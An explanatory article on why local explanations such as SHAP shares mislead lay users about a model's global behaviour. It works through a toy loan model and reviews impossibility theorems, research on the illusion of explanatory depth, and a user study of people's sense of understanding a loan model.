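# How lay users form a picture of a whole AI model from explanations of single cases, and whether their sense of understanding survives a test

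## What does a local explanation show, and why does it not settle how the whole model behaves?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to help people understand the outputs of machine learning models. Many of these models are too complicated to read directly. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of a hundred or so decision trees, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind at once. A common workaround is to explain one output at a time. When a lender's model rates a loan request as risky, the applicant might see a short list of reasons with the rating: a bad item on her credit report raised the risk, and her steady job lowered it.

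A list of this sort is a local explanation, meaning an account of why a model gave one particular prediction. Suppose that the applicant's brother, who also has a bad credit item but lives in the country, wants to borrow from the same lender. The two of them may learn very little about his request from her explanation, even though the same model will rate them both. This is partly because of arithmetic and partly because there is a limit to what anyone could deduce from such a list.

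The brother and sister are lay users, people with no training in machine learning who use a model or are affected by it. To guess his rating, they need some global understanding, a grasp of how the model behaves across all cases. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues observed that explainable systems often explain single predictions and leave users to work out the overall behaviour. Users form a mental model, which is their picture of how the system works. They use this picture to predict what the system will do, and it can be wrong without their noticing.

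### A loan model with two features

A feature is one input that a model uses, such as income or credit history. The smallest model that shows the difficulty has two yes/no features: whether the applicant has a bad credit item, and whether the applicant's home is rural. In this example, which uses invented figures, the four possible combinations are equally common among applicants. The model estimates the risk of default at 20% for someone with neither, 60% for someone with only the bad credit item, 40% for someone with only the rural home, and 40% for someone with both.

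So the credit item adds 40 points to the risk of someone who lives in town and nothing to the risk of someone who lives in the country. This is called an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

Those four percentages are the entire model, so they would be a perfect global explanation, one that describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The list of weights is also a global explanation for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies. Larger models can rarely be described so briefly. Even the small loan model that Chromik and colleagues built for their experiment, with seven categorical features, has 384 possible combinations of inputs.

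Local explanations come in several forms, and the toy model is small enough to try each one out.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Say the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%. The sister, who lives in town and has a credit item, has a risk of 60%. If she clears the item, her risk drops to 20% and she gets the loan, so "clear the credit item" is a correct counterfactual explanation for her. The same advice would not help her brother, who has a credit item but lives outside town. His risk is 40%, and it stays there if he clears the item. It rises to 60% if he moves to town and keeps the item, and falls to 20% only if he does both.

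An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The curve can bend and flatten for a feature like income, but it has only two points for a yes/no feature. The sister's curve for the credit item rises from 20% without it to 60% with it, while her brother's stays at 40%. Anyone who saw both curves would notice the interaction, but someone who saw only hers would have no reason to suspect it.

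The most common form in practice is feature attribution, which gives each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. The sister's list of reasons was an informal version of it. With a number beside each reason, the list starts to look like a scoring table, with fixed points for a credit item or a rural home that could be added up for anyone. Whether the numbers can be read that way depends on how they were produced.

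### How SHAP divides a prediction

The best-known source of local explanations is SHAP, a feature attribution method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It builds on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing joint earnings among players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is what they have earned. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea into machine learning in 2010, and dates its wide adoption from Lundberg and Lee's paper.

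The share of feature *i*, its Shapley value, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *S* ranges over every group of features that excludes *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* take this applicant's values and all the others vary as they do across applicants. The square bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

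The formula can be understood as a procedure that reveals an applicant's features one at a time. Before any feature is revealed, the best estimate of the model's prediction is the average prediction over everybody, called the base value. Each feature moves the estimate up or down, and once all of them are revealed, the estimate equals the model's actual prediction for this person. How far a feature moves the estimate depends on which features were revealed before it, so SHAP averages the feature's effect over every possible order. The number of orders grows quickly, from two for two features to 5,040 for seven, which is why working implementations rely on shortcuts and approximations.

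In any single order the moves add up to the gap between the base value and the prediction, so the averaged moves do too:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

where φ₀ is the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. In the loan system of Chromik and colleagues the base value was 32%, and for one of the requests on display the fact that the borrower had three or more dependents contributed minus 7 points.

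Lundberg and Lee also showed that exactly one explanation that adds up contributions in this way has local accuracy along with two other properties. The first is that a feature missing from the case gets a share of zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are doing, its share does not shrink. This uniqueness accounts for a good part of SHAP's appeal, but the three properties concern how to divide up one prediction and guarantee nothing about the next applicant.

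### The same numbers on another applicant

The base value of the toy model is the average of 20, 60, 40 and 40, which is 40%.

The sister has a credit item, lives in town and has a risk of 60%. The figure starts at 40%. If the credit item is revealed first, the figure rises 10 points to 50%, the average for applicants with a credit item (half are at 60%, half at 40%). Revealing that she lives in town then adds another 10 points. If her home is revealed first, the figure stays at 40%, the average for applicants in town (half are at 20%, half at 60%), and the credit item then adds 20 points. Averaged over the two orders, the credit item gets +15 and living in town gets +5, which added to the starting 40 gives 60.

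An applicant with clean credit and a rural home has a risk of 40%. Adding credit first lowers the figure from 40 to 30, and adding the home then raises it back to 40. If the home comes first, the figure stays at 40 at both steps. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives −5 for clean credit and +5 for the rural home, and 40 − 5 + 5 = 40. The same procedure gives the other two rows.

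| Applicant | Model's risk | Share of the credit feature | Share of the home feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean credit, town | 20% | −15 | −5 |
| Credit item, town | 60% | +15 | +5 |
| Clean credit, rural | 40% | −5 | +5 |
| Credit item, rural | 40% | +5 | −5 |

Suppose the brother has seen two of these explanations, his sister's and that of a rural neighbour with clean credit. He notes that a credit item counts +15 and a rural home counts +5. He has both, so he adds 20 to the base value of 40 and gets 60%, but the model's figure for him is 40%.

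Both explanations were exact, with no sampling error, approximation or attempt to deceive. The brother went wrong by treating +15 as the fixed value of a credit item. It is the item's share in the file of somebody who lives in town, and in his own file the same item gets +5. He had one clue, though only a suspicious reader would have caught it. Living in town counted +5 for his sister and living in the country counted +5 for the neighbour, which could not both happen if the model gave each item a fixed value.

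His shortcut is reasonable, because it works perfectly for some models. If we change one figure, so that an applicant with both features has a risk of 80%, the credit item adds 40 points wherever a person lives. The base value rises to 50%, a credit item gets +20 in every file that has one, and a rural home gets +10. The sum 50 + 20 + 10 gives the correct 80%. A model like this is called additive, because each feature makes its own contribution whatever the others are. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that additive models are the setting where Shapley values agree with intuition. In other models, the shares can give almost no information. In one of the paper's examples, a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero. Every feature then gets an identical share of the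 prediction, even if one input is far larger than the rest.

SHAP produces the same kind of list of signed numbers whether or not the model is additive, so a lay user cannot tell from the list which kind of model it explains.

The two explanations did hold some information about the brother. A reader who knew that the model had only two yes/no features, with all combinations equally common, could have worked out his rating. Four risks that average 40% must sum to 160. The two visible predictions account for 100, which leaves 60 for the other two applicants. The sister's +15 means that those two risks differ by 20 points, so they must be 40% and 20%, and the brother's is the higher. But people don't read a lender's letter this way, and the calculation works only if the reader knows how small the model is.

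### A share is not the effect of a change

People who get an unwelcome prediction usually want to know what to do about it, and a list of signed contributions can mislead them. In the brother's file, the credit item has a share of +5, but clearing it leaves his risk at 40% instead of lowering it by about 5 points. Moving to town would raise his risk by 20 points, although the −5 share for his rural home suggests an increase of only 5.

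His sister's list, by contrast, understates the effect of her credit item, which has a share of +15 even though clearing it would lower her risk by 40.

Interaction explains only part of this. Even in the additive version, a credit item gets a share of +20 in every file that has one, yet clearing it lowers the risk by 40. The numbers differ because the share is measured against the average applicant, and half of all applicants have a credit item. The drop of 40 is measured against an applicant who has none. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the share as the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Here the weight is 40 and the difference is one half, so the share is 20.

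Replacing the average with an applicant whom the lender would approve, the one with clean credit in town at 20%, does not fix this. Repeating the card procedure for the brother with this baseline gives the credit item +20 and the rural home 0, but clearing the item still does nothing for him. Kumar and colleagues explain that even with a desirable case as the baseline, the effect of changing one input is only one of several steps that the Shapley value averages.

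They also give a simpler counterexample with only one feature, so no interaction is possible. The model is *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², and *x* follows a standard normal distribution, centred on zero. A person with *x* = 1 has a score of 2. The average score is 0, so the feature's share is +2. Seeing that an above-average *x* has helped, this person might try to raise it further to get a higher score. But the curve peaks at *x* = 1, so any change in *x* lowers the score.

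Shares also depend on how the data set splits information into columns. Suppose we add a third feature to the loan model, a debt-collection notice, and every applicant with a bad credit item has one and nobody else does. The model's prediction for every real applicant can stay the same. But computing the shares now requires a decision about how the hidden features vary when they are correlated with the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee's definition lets them vary as they do among applicants who share the visible values. The sister's explanation then changes from +15 for the credit item and +5 for living in town to three equal shares of about +6.7, so her home now appears to matter as much as her credit item. Kumar and colleagues derived the general formula for this case and noted that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers. The usual alternative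 lets the hidden features vary independently of the visible ones. The explanation then depends partly on predictions for people who cannot exist, such as an applicant with a collection notice and no bad credit item.

A share is still a correct answer to the rather specialised question of how to divide the difference between this prediction and the average one. It is easy to find experiments in which lay users mistake it for an answer to a different question.

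### Asking people and testing them

To find out whether someone like the brother has understood the model, researchers can ask him or give him a task. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the model, usually on a rating scale or by agreeing with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Demonstrated understanding is how well they do on tasks that require understanding the model. Rong and colleagues, who call these subjective and objective understanding, report that the two often differ.

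Two tasks recur throughout the research. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, they say how a change to the input would change the output. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) defines both formally for a model that sorts cases into two classes. In its forward task, the participant sees the input *x* and is correct if their estimate equals the model's output *f*(*x*). In its counterfactual task, the participant changes one attribute to produce a new input *x*′, and succeeds if *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*). Other researchers make the change themselves and ask participants for the result.

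The brother fails both tests. He puts the risk of a rural applicant with a credit item at 60%, when the model's output is 40%. He also wrongly predicts that the risk would fall if that applicant cleared the item. He may still rate his understanding highly, because he has studied two accurate explanations and can recite their numbers.

The tasks test different things. With the four percentages in front of him, he could do either task by looking up the answer. With only the SHAP shares for a case, he could do forward simulation on that same case by adding the shares, which sum to the prediction, so a correct answer would not show that he understands the whole model. To test his global understanding, a researcher has to ask him about a case whose explanation he has not seen.

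### The impossibility theorems

A toy example proves that an error is possible, but not whether it is general to the method or limited to contrived tables. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) addressed how general the problem is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They showed that for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear feature attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses it to infer how the model behaves.

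A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value, which is the adding-up rule under another name. It is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks, meet both conditions. A class of models is rich enough if its members can behave one way close to a given case and very differently further away, as neural networks easily can.

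"Random guessing" also has an exact meaning. Suppose a loan officer wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower this applicant's risk, and has only the attribution to go on. She might adopt the rule that a negative share for income means more income would lower the risk. The rule's hit rate is how often it detects the effect when the effect is there, and its false alarm rate is how often it reports the effect when it is absent. By the theorem, the hit rate of any rule she could adopt is no higher than its false alarm rate in the worst case over the models in the class, which is no better than tossing a coin.

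This is largely because of the adding-up rule, which ties the attributions to the average prediction over the whole population, and so to what the model does with people who are nothing like this applicant. A flexible model can slope upwards or downwards near her and compensate elsewhere, so that the officer sees the same attribution either way.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to tasks that people often want explanations for: working out how the model responds near a case, finding features it relies on for bad reasons, and advising someone on how to get a better outcome.

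The theorem does not apply to linear models or other simple ones, which lack the flexibility the proof requires. It also assumes inputs that can take many values, so that a model's behavior can change between one case and the next. The two-feature loan model therefore illustrates the same problem but is not an instance of the theorem. The theorem does not rule out using gradients, which measure the model's slope at exactly the applicant's values, to answer questions about tiny changes. It shows that attributions can fail for some models in the class, so a particular lender's network might still be well behaved, although the attribution alone gives no assurance of that.

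The theorem also doesn't apply to the most direct method, which is to run the model again with the changed input and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this method. Once someone has stated precisely what they want to know, simply running the model repeatedly can beat many of the more elaborate attribution methods. The brother could have typed his own details into the lender's form and seen the 40% himself.

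### How simple a model has to be

In a later theoretical paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (revised in November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that local explanations can illuminate from models that they cannot. They represent what the recipient already knows as a class of models that might be behind the prediction. The prediction rules out every model in the class that would have given this applicant a different figure, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, on some random sample of other cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than was possible before the explanation. If it is uninformative, every pattern of predictions that was possible for any group of other applicants before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

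By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative once there is a known cap on the depth. This is because, when features vary continuously, the SHAP shares for one case depend only on the overall average and on the predictions for cases that match it exactly in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can isolate any number of other applicants, each in a tiny region, and assign them any risk without changing those shares. The same problem applies to additive models if their component functions are trees of unlimited depth. The +20 for a credit item carried over because a yes/no feature has only two values, but a share for an income of exactly $41,300 need not carry over to an income of $41,400.

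If a lender guarantees that a counterfactual explanation gives the nearest case with a different outcome, the explanation is informative for every class of models that Günther and colleagues examine, because everyone closer to the applicant than that case must share the applicant's outcome. However, software normally finds counterfactuals by a search that does not guarantee this. The applicant then learns only the outcome of one other case, which for flexible models does not determine the outcomes of the cases around it.

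Günther and colleagues prove that, for the same flexible classes, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. This is the most discouraging of these results for anyone who hopes to build global understanding from local explanations, since even a thousand of them would not gradually reveal how the whole model behaves. Better presentation cannot help either, because no layout can display information that the explanation does not contain.

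Günther and colleagues use a strict standard, under which an explanation counts only if it excludes possibilities with certainty. This leaves room to disagree about how worrying their result is. People don't usually reason that way, and a user who assumes that a lender's model is fairly smooth will often be right. The proofs also apply only to data in tables. The researchers acknowledge that the theory has yet to be extended to users who rule out models with high probability, and that local explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or finding bugs. But they argue that people expect more than a heuristic when a decision has legal or medical consequences.

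They also say clearly that an informative explanation may not be a helpful one. They prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid. The loan table is a very small example of such a model, and the brother still came away with the wrong figure. They propose giving people a statement of how simple or how stable the model is along with each explanation. They leave it to future research to work out how to word that statement so that a loan applicant could use it.

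## Why do people feel they understand things they cannot explain?

The brother in the loan example was confident in his 60% because he had read two accurate explanations and followed every line. Psychologists call this kind of confidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain or apply it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which found that people overestimated how well they understood zippers, helicopters and toilets.

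### Rating, explaining and rating again

Their first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students. The students first studied worked examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge to learn how to use a seven-point scale of understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, including the can opener and the zipper.

For four of the items, participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one works and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a diagnostic question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to forward flight, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both how well they had understood the item at the start and how well they understood it now.

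Students rated their understanding lower after writing an explanation, and lower again after answering the diagnostic question. After reading the expert's explanation, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow and that their present understanding was much deeper. The earlier fall was probably not just tiredness or discouragement, because students would then have had little reason to raise their ratings again.

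Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern at a less selective university. Warning people in advance that they would have to explain made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an effect size of *d* = 0.49 for two of the early studies, meaning the average rating fell by about half the typical spread in ratings.

General overconfidence would make people's ratings of their own knowledge drop for any kind of knowledge, so Rozenblit and Keil repeated the test with facts (the capitals of countries), everyday procedures and the plots of films. The drop was smaller for capitals than for devices, and small or absent for procedures and plots. Results for natural phenomena, such as tides and earthquakes, were much like those for devices.

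*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the same contrast among 163 people in Germany, nearly all of them students. Half of them explained a zipper, a sewing machine and a tachometer. The others explained how to tie a tie, cook pasta and drive from Bamberg to Nuremberg. After explaining, people rated their own understanding significantly lower for the devices but not for the procedures. But the average first rating was only about 2.6 out of 7 for the devices, against 4.3 for the procedures, so people claimed little understanding of the devices even before they tried to explain them.

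### Four sources of the feeling

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why people overrate this kind of knowledge in particular.

People may confuse what they can see with what they remember. Anyone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals drive the back wheel, and can easily mistake this for something they already knew. In 2006 Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested what people know about bicycles when they can't see one. She gave 81 people, few of them regular cyclists, an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. Of these, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired how the bicycle worked. Many drew the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. When they only had to pick the correct picture out of four, 40% still went wrong,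 so poor drawing does not explain the errors. Among 68 cycling experts, 9% went wrong when drawing and 13% when picking a picture.

Rozenblit and Keil found some direct evidence for this source. People initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger proportion of visible parts. But *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) points out that devices that hide their parts, like televisions, also tend to have more parts, so they may just be harder to understand.

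The second source is confusing knowledge of what parts are called, or what they are for, with knowledge of how they work. "The handle lifts the valve and the tank empties into the bowl" is true of many toilets and sounds complete, but it doesn't explain why the bowl then empties itself and stops. A lender's list of reasons can cause similar confusion, since it names the parts of a decision (income, credit history, home) without showing how the model combines them.

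Explanations also have no clear end point, so people have no obvious way to check in advance whether they could complete one. An explanation of a zipper could stop at the slider, or go on to the shape of the teeth, or to why metal of that shape holds under tension. By contrast, people know whether they can name the capital of Peru, and they can tell when pasta is cooked.

The last source is lack of practice at explaining how things work. Most adults have told hundreds of stories and given plenty of directions, and have noticed when they got stuck. Hardly anyone has had to explain how a zipper works, so people have few failures to remember when someone asks how well they understand it.

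All four causes are plausible, but psychologists have not settled how much each contributes. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found larger drops for historical topics that people thought they ought to know about, which would make social pressure a fifth cause. But in their 2024 experiment with 255 students, neither the social desirability of a topic nor a distracting memory task directly affected the drop. In an exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory task showed a larger illusion.

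### Knowledge that belongs to someone else

Other people's knowledge can also make people feel that they understand something. According to research that Zemla and Corral review, people rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher if they hear that scientists understand it, and higher again if they have access to the internet.

Chatbots may strengthen this effect. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four questions such as "How do zippers work?" One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned texts prepared in advance. A second group read the same texts without being told where they came from, and a third read nothing. Everyone predicted how good an explanation they could give, wrote one and then rated it. Ratings fell most from prediction to final rating in the chatbot group, by an estimated 0.54 more than among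 readers of the same texts and 0.90 more than in the group that read nothing. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the other readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that their explanations were less accurate. The two groups of readers differed both in whether they asked the questions and in whether they knew a chatbot had answered, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in results. The experiment tested how well students understood things like zippers and did not test whether they understood ChatGPT itself, which is the kind of understanding a loan applicant needs of a lender's model.

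### Abstract thinking or an ambiguous question

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla offered a more unified account in *Missing the Trees for the Forest* (2010), based on construal level, which is how abstractly someone thinks about a thing. For example, people can think of making a list abstractly, as "getting organized", or concretely, as "writing things down". They proposed that people judge their understanding of a pen while thinking about it abstractly, as something to write with, and discover the missing details only when they have to describe it concretely.

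In one of their experiments, people rated how well they understood either how a ballpoint pen works or how its parts enable it to work. Those asked about the parts gave lower first ratings, and their ratings dropped less. In another, the researchers put people in an abstract or a concrete frame of mind by asking why or how they do ordinary things like getting dressed. This changed the size of the drop but not the first ratings. This result fits the theory poorly, since the overestimate is supposed to occur in the first rating.

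Körner and colleagues then looked for the link in two larger samples, of 202 and 242 people, using a 25-item questionnaire on abstract and concrete thinking. They found practically no correlation between abstract thinking and the size of the drop. They also ran a p-curve analysis of the 2010 results, which means they checked how the statistically significant p-values were distributed. A real effect should produce many very small p-values, while a flat distribution, or one bunched just under the 0.05 threshold, suggests chance or selective reporting. The curve was flatter than they would expect even from badly underpowered studies of a real effect. However, the curve rested on only six p-values, and a questionnaire about general habits of thought may not capture the shifts in thinking that an experimental instruction can produce. Still, the construal account now looks weaker than its frequent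 citation suggests.

The result with the word "parts" has a simpler explanation, which Zemla later pursued with Corral. "Do you understand how this works?" can mean "Can you use it?" or "Do you know what goes on inside?" Zemla and Corral asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices. Half saw an ordinary photograph of each device, and half saw it opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with their parts exposed, and 40 of the 41 devices were rated lower when their parts were exposed. In a second experiment, without pictures, people answered true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions before rating their understanding. Those asked about mechanisms again gave lower ratings.

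Nobody in these experiments had to explain a device or found out that they had got anything wrong. The photographs alone changed ratings by more than a point, which is more than explaining changed them for devices in any of the three studies by Körner and colleagues. Participants in the 2002 procedure see worked examples of deep and shallow understanding, but these students did not, which probably left more room for them to misread the question. Users who are asked only whether they "understand" a system may therefore truthfully answer a different question from the one intended.

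### Was the first rating wrong?

The usual interpretation of the drop in ratings is that people discover their first rating was too high. They might instead have changed their standard. Someone who rates their understanding of a zipper a 5, writes a paragraph about it and then rates it a 4 may not have changed their mind about how much they know, only about how much a 5 requires.

Körner and colleagues provide an unusually good check on people's ratings of their own understanding, because five trained judges read the written explanations and scored the understanding in them on the same seven-point scale. The three studies mainly tested whether power makes the illusion of understanding worse. In the first two, some participants imagined a position of power, such as choosing a flatmate, and others imagined needing a room or a job. Power had very little effect. The figures for devices are more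 interesting for what they show about the ratings.

| Participants | First rating | Rating after explaining | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, high power | 2.61 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| Study 1, low power | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| Study 2, high power | 3.33 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| Study 2, low power | 3.45 | 3.14 | 3.54 |
| Study 3, all participants | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 |

Every group lowered its ratings after explaining, but the judges' scores agreed with the lower rating only in the first row. In the next three rows, the first rating was close to the judges' scores, and people then rated themselves too low. In the last row, even the lowered rating was 0.9 points too high. Differences in effort may account for some of this, because the judges could score only what people took the trouble to write. Study 2 offered vouchers for the best performance, whereas the prize in Study 3 did not depend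 on performance.

Other evidence also suggests that a general change of standard partly explains why ratings fall after people try to explain something. Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, had 74 students rate their understanding of 12 household devices, explain six of them and then rate all 12 again. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and it fell more for the devices the students had not explained than for those they had. Trying to explain some devices evidently made the students doubt their understanding of others. Wilson and Marsh suspect that the students overgeneralised, though some of the doubt may have been justified. The unexplained devices also always came last, after six difficult attempts at explanation, which could have enlarged the difference.

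But the drop in ratings does carry some information about what people know. In an earlier study, Wilson and Marsh found that ratings fell more for people whose explanations contained fewer causal links. In experiments on political policies that Zemla and Corral describe, people lowered their ratings after explaining how a policy works but not after listing reasons for it. Writing something and then rating oneself again is therefore not enough to produce the drop.

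Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time, is a less serious worry here. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which non-experts overrate their skills, to it. Regression would matter if researchers had people explain only the devices they had rated highest. In the standard procedure, researchers choose the devices beforehand, so regression should not lower the average rating. It could still mislead anyone who looks only at the most confident participants and sees that their ratings fall furthest.

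A falling rating is thus poor evidence of an earlier error unless something besides ratings confirms the error. The fall can also be too small to reflect the size of the error. In Lawson's first experiment, people rated their knowledge of bicycles at 4.6 out of 7 before the drawing task and 4.5 after it, even though more than four in ten had just designed a bicycle that would not work. People who gave themselves higher first ratings did tend to make fewer errors (a correlation of about −0.43), but without the drawings, the ratings would not have revealed that anything was wrong.

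### Doctors and algorithms

People's sense of understanding a decision depends partly on whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked people how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, decides whether a skin blemish might be cancerous. People then wrote out the process and rated their understanding again. Explaining the process lowered the ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests that much of people's apparent better understanding of the doctor was illusory. Even so, feeling that they didn't understand algorithms made people more reluctant to use them for medical care.

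Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), found that people feel they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, and traced this partly to projection. People have an intuitive idea of how they would make a decision, and they assume that another person would make it in much the same way. They are less likely to assume this of an algorithm.

Lay users who think of an AI model as a black box start with lower ratings of their own understanding, so there is less false confidence for a test to expose. But a local explanation gives reasons like those a human loan officer might give, which could lead applicants to fill in the rest from their own idea of sensible lending. This is a conjecture, since neither team was studying feature attributions. Chromik and colleagues came closer to the question when they adapted the 2002 procedure to a loan model and its SHAP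 explanations.

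## Does lay users' sense of understanding a model survive a test?

Chromik and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations lead lay users to overestimate how well they understand a model, as people do with everyday objects such as zippers. They studied 40 people on video calls with a moderator and 107 crowd workers who took part alone. Both groups did poorly at predicting a loan model's output, and both ended the session less sure that they understood the model than they had been after exploring its explanations. The moderated participants lost most of their confidence when they tried to write down how the model worked, while the crowd workers lost theirs only when they saw their scores.

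### The loan table

Participants played a private lender on a fictional crowd lending platform, where individuals lend money to strangers over the internet. They worked with a spreadsheet-like table of 16 loan requests, one per row, showing the borrower's details and the model's predicted risk of default. Shading explained the predictions. Red cells marked details that raised the predicted risk, blue cells marked details that lowered it, and a deeper colour meant a larger SHAP value. Hovering over a cell showed the size of the effect in percentage points. The researchers left out effects smaller than one point.

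Users could sort the table by any column, for example to group all the rural borrowers. They could replace the 16 requests with a new set as often as they liked. They could also invent a borrower in a what-if row and get the model's prediction.

Unlike the brother in the toy example, participants could check any case they wondered about, and with enough patience they could have tried all 384 possible inputs. So the wrong answers they gave later must be due partly to how they used the table and how long they spent on it, and not only to the limits of SHAP.

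The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Chromik and colleagues trained it on a public data set of 614 loan requests that is often used for teaching, and used only the seven categorical columns so that participants would have less to take in. Its accuracy was 0.83 on the fifth of the data that they had held back. Participants had to predict the model's output, not whether the borrower would repay, so an answer that matched the output was correct even when the model was wrong.

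Each set of 16 rows contained four correct predictions of default, four correct predictions of repayment and four mistakes of each kind. The model was therefore wrong in half the cases participants saw, although it was right about five times in six overall. The aim was to show a wide range of risks, but it also meant that people formed their picture of the model from an untypical selection of borrowers.

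### Five stages and a scale with fixed points

The moderated participants came from a university mailing list in Munich, and all but one were under 35. The crowd workers came from Prolific, a recruitment platform, lived in many countries and had to hold at least an undergraduate degree. Chromik and colleagues describe both groups as educated lay users. This is roughly right, but 8 of the 40 moderated participants and 25 of the 107 crowd workers said they had some practical knowledge of AI.

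The procedure follows the 2002 experiments on zippers and helicopters, with a model in place of the device:

1. The crowd workers spent five minutes with the table without any shading and tried to work out how the AI formed its predictions. The moderated group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions in general.
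4. They took a test of eight questions.
5. They saw their own answers beside the model's, with the SHAP explanation for each request and their total out of eight.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers had defined three of the levels at the start. Someone at level 1 thinks they can name the features the model uses and what it predicts. At level 4, they think they understand how important the features are relative to each other. At level 7, they think they also know how much each particular value counts and which features interact.

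These definitions are clearly better than asking people whether they "understand" a system, because people are less likely to mistake the question for one about using the system.

### How the ratings moved

| Stage just completed | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
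| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' average rating of their own understanding by 0.42, a statistically significant increase, and 53 of the 107 rated themselves higher than before. But they had already rated themselves above 4 after five minutes with predictions alone. Before anyone had shown them which features matter most in the model, they had therefore claimed to know, according to the definitions they had just read.

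It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the content of the explanations. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation is available makes people feel they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. Time could also have contributed, since every crowd worker saw the plain table first and the shaded one second, and no comparison group kept the plain table for the second stage.

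Writing an account of the model lowered the moderated group's average rating by 0.65, a significant drop, and 19 of the 40 participants dropped by at least one level. The crowd workers' average fell by only 0.14, which was not significant, but 27 of them gave a lower rating. Others must have gained at least 11 levels in total for the average to fall so little, so some people evidently felt they understood the model better after writing.

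Taking the test did not significantly change either group's ratings, and the moderated group's average rose slightly. Chromik and colleagues had expected ratings to fall, as they did after the diagnostic questions in the 2002 study. The format may explain the difference, because a student asked how to pick a cylinder lock can run out of things to say, while someone taking a multiple-choice test can always choose an answer.

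The results then lowered the ratings in both groups, by 0.37 for the moderated participants and 0.99 for the crowd workers. From the shaded table to the end of the procedure, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their rating.

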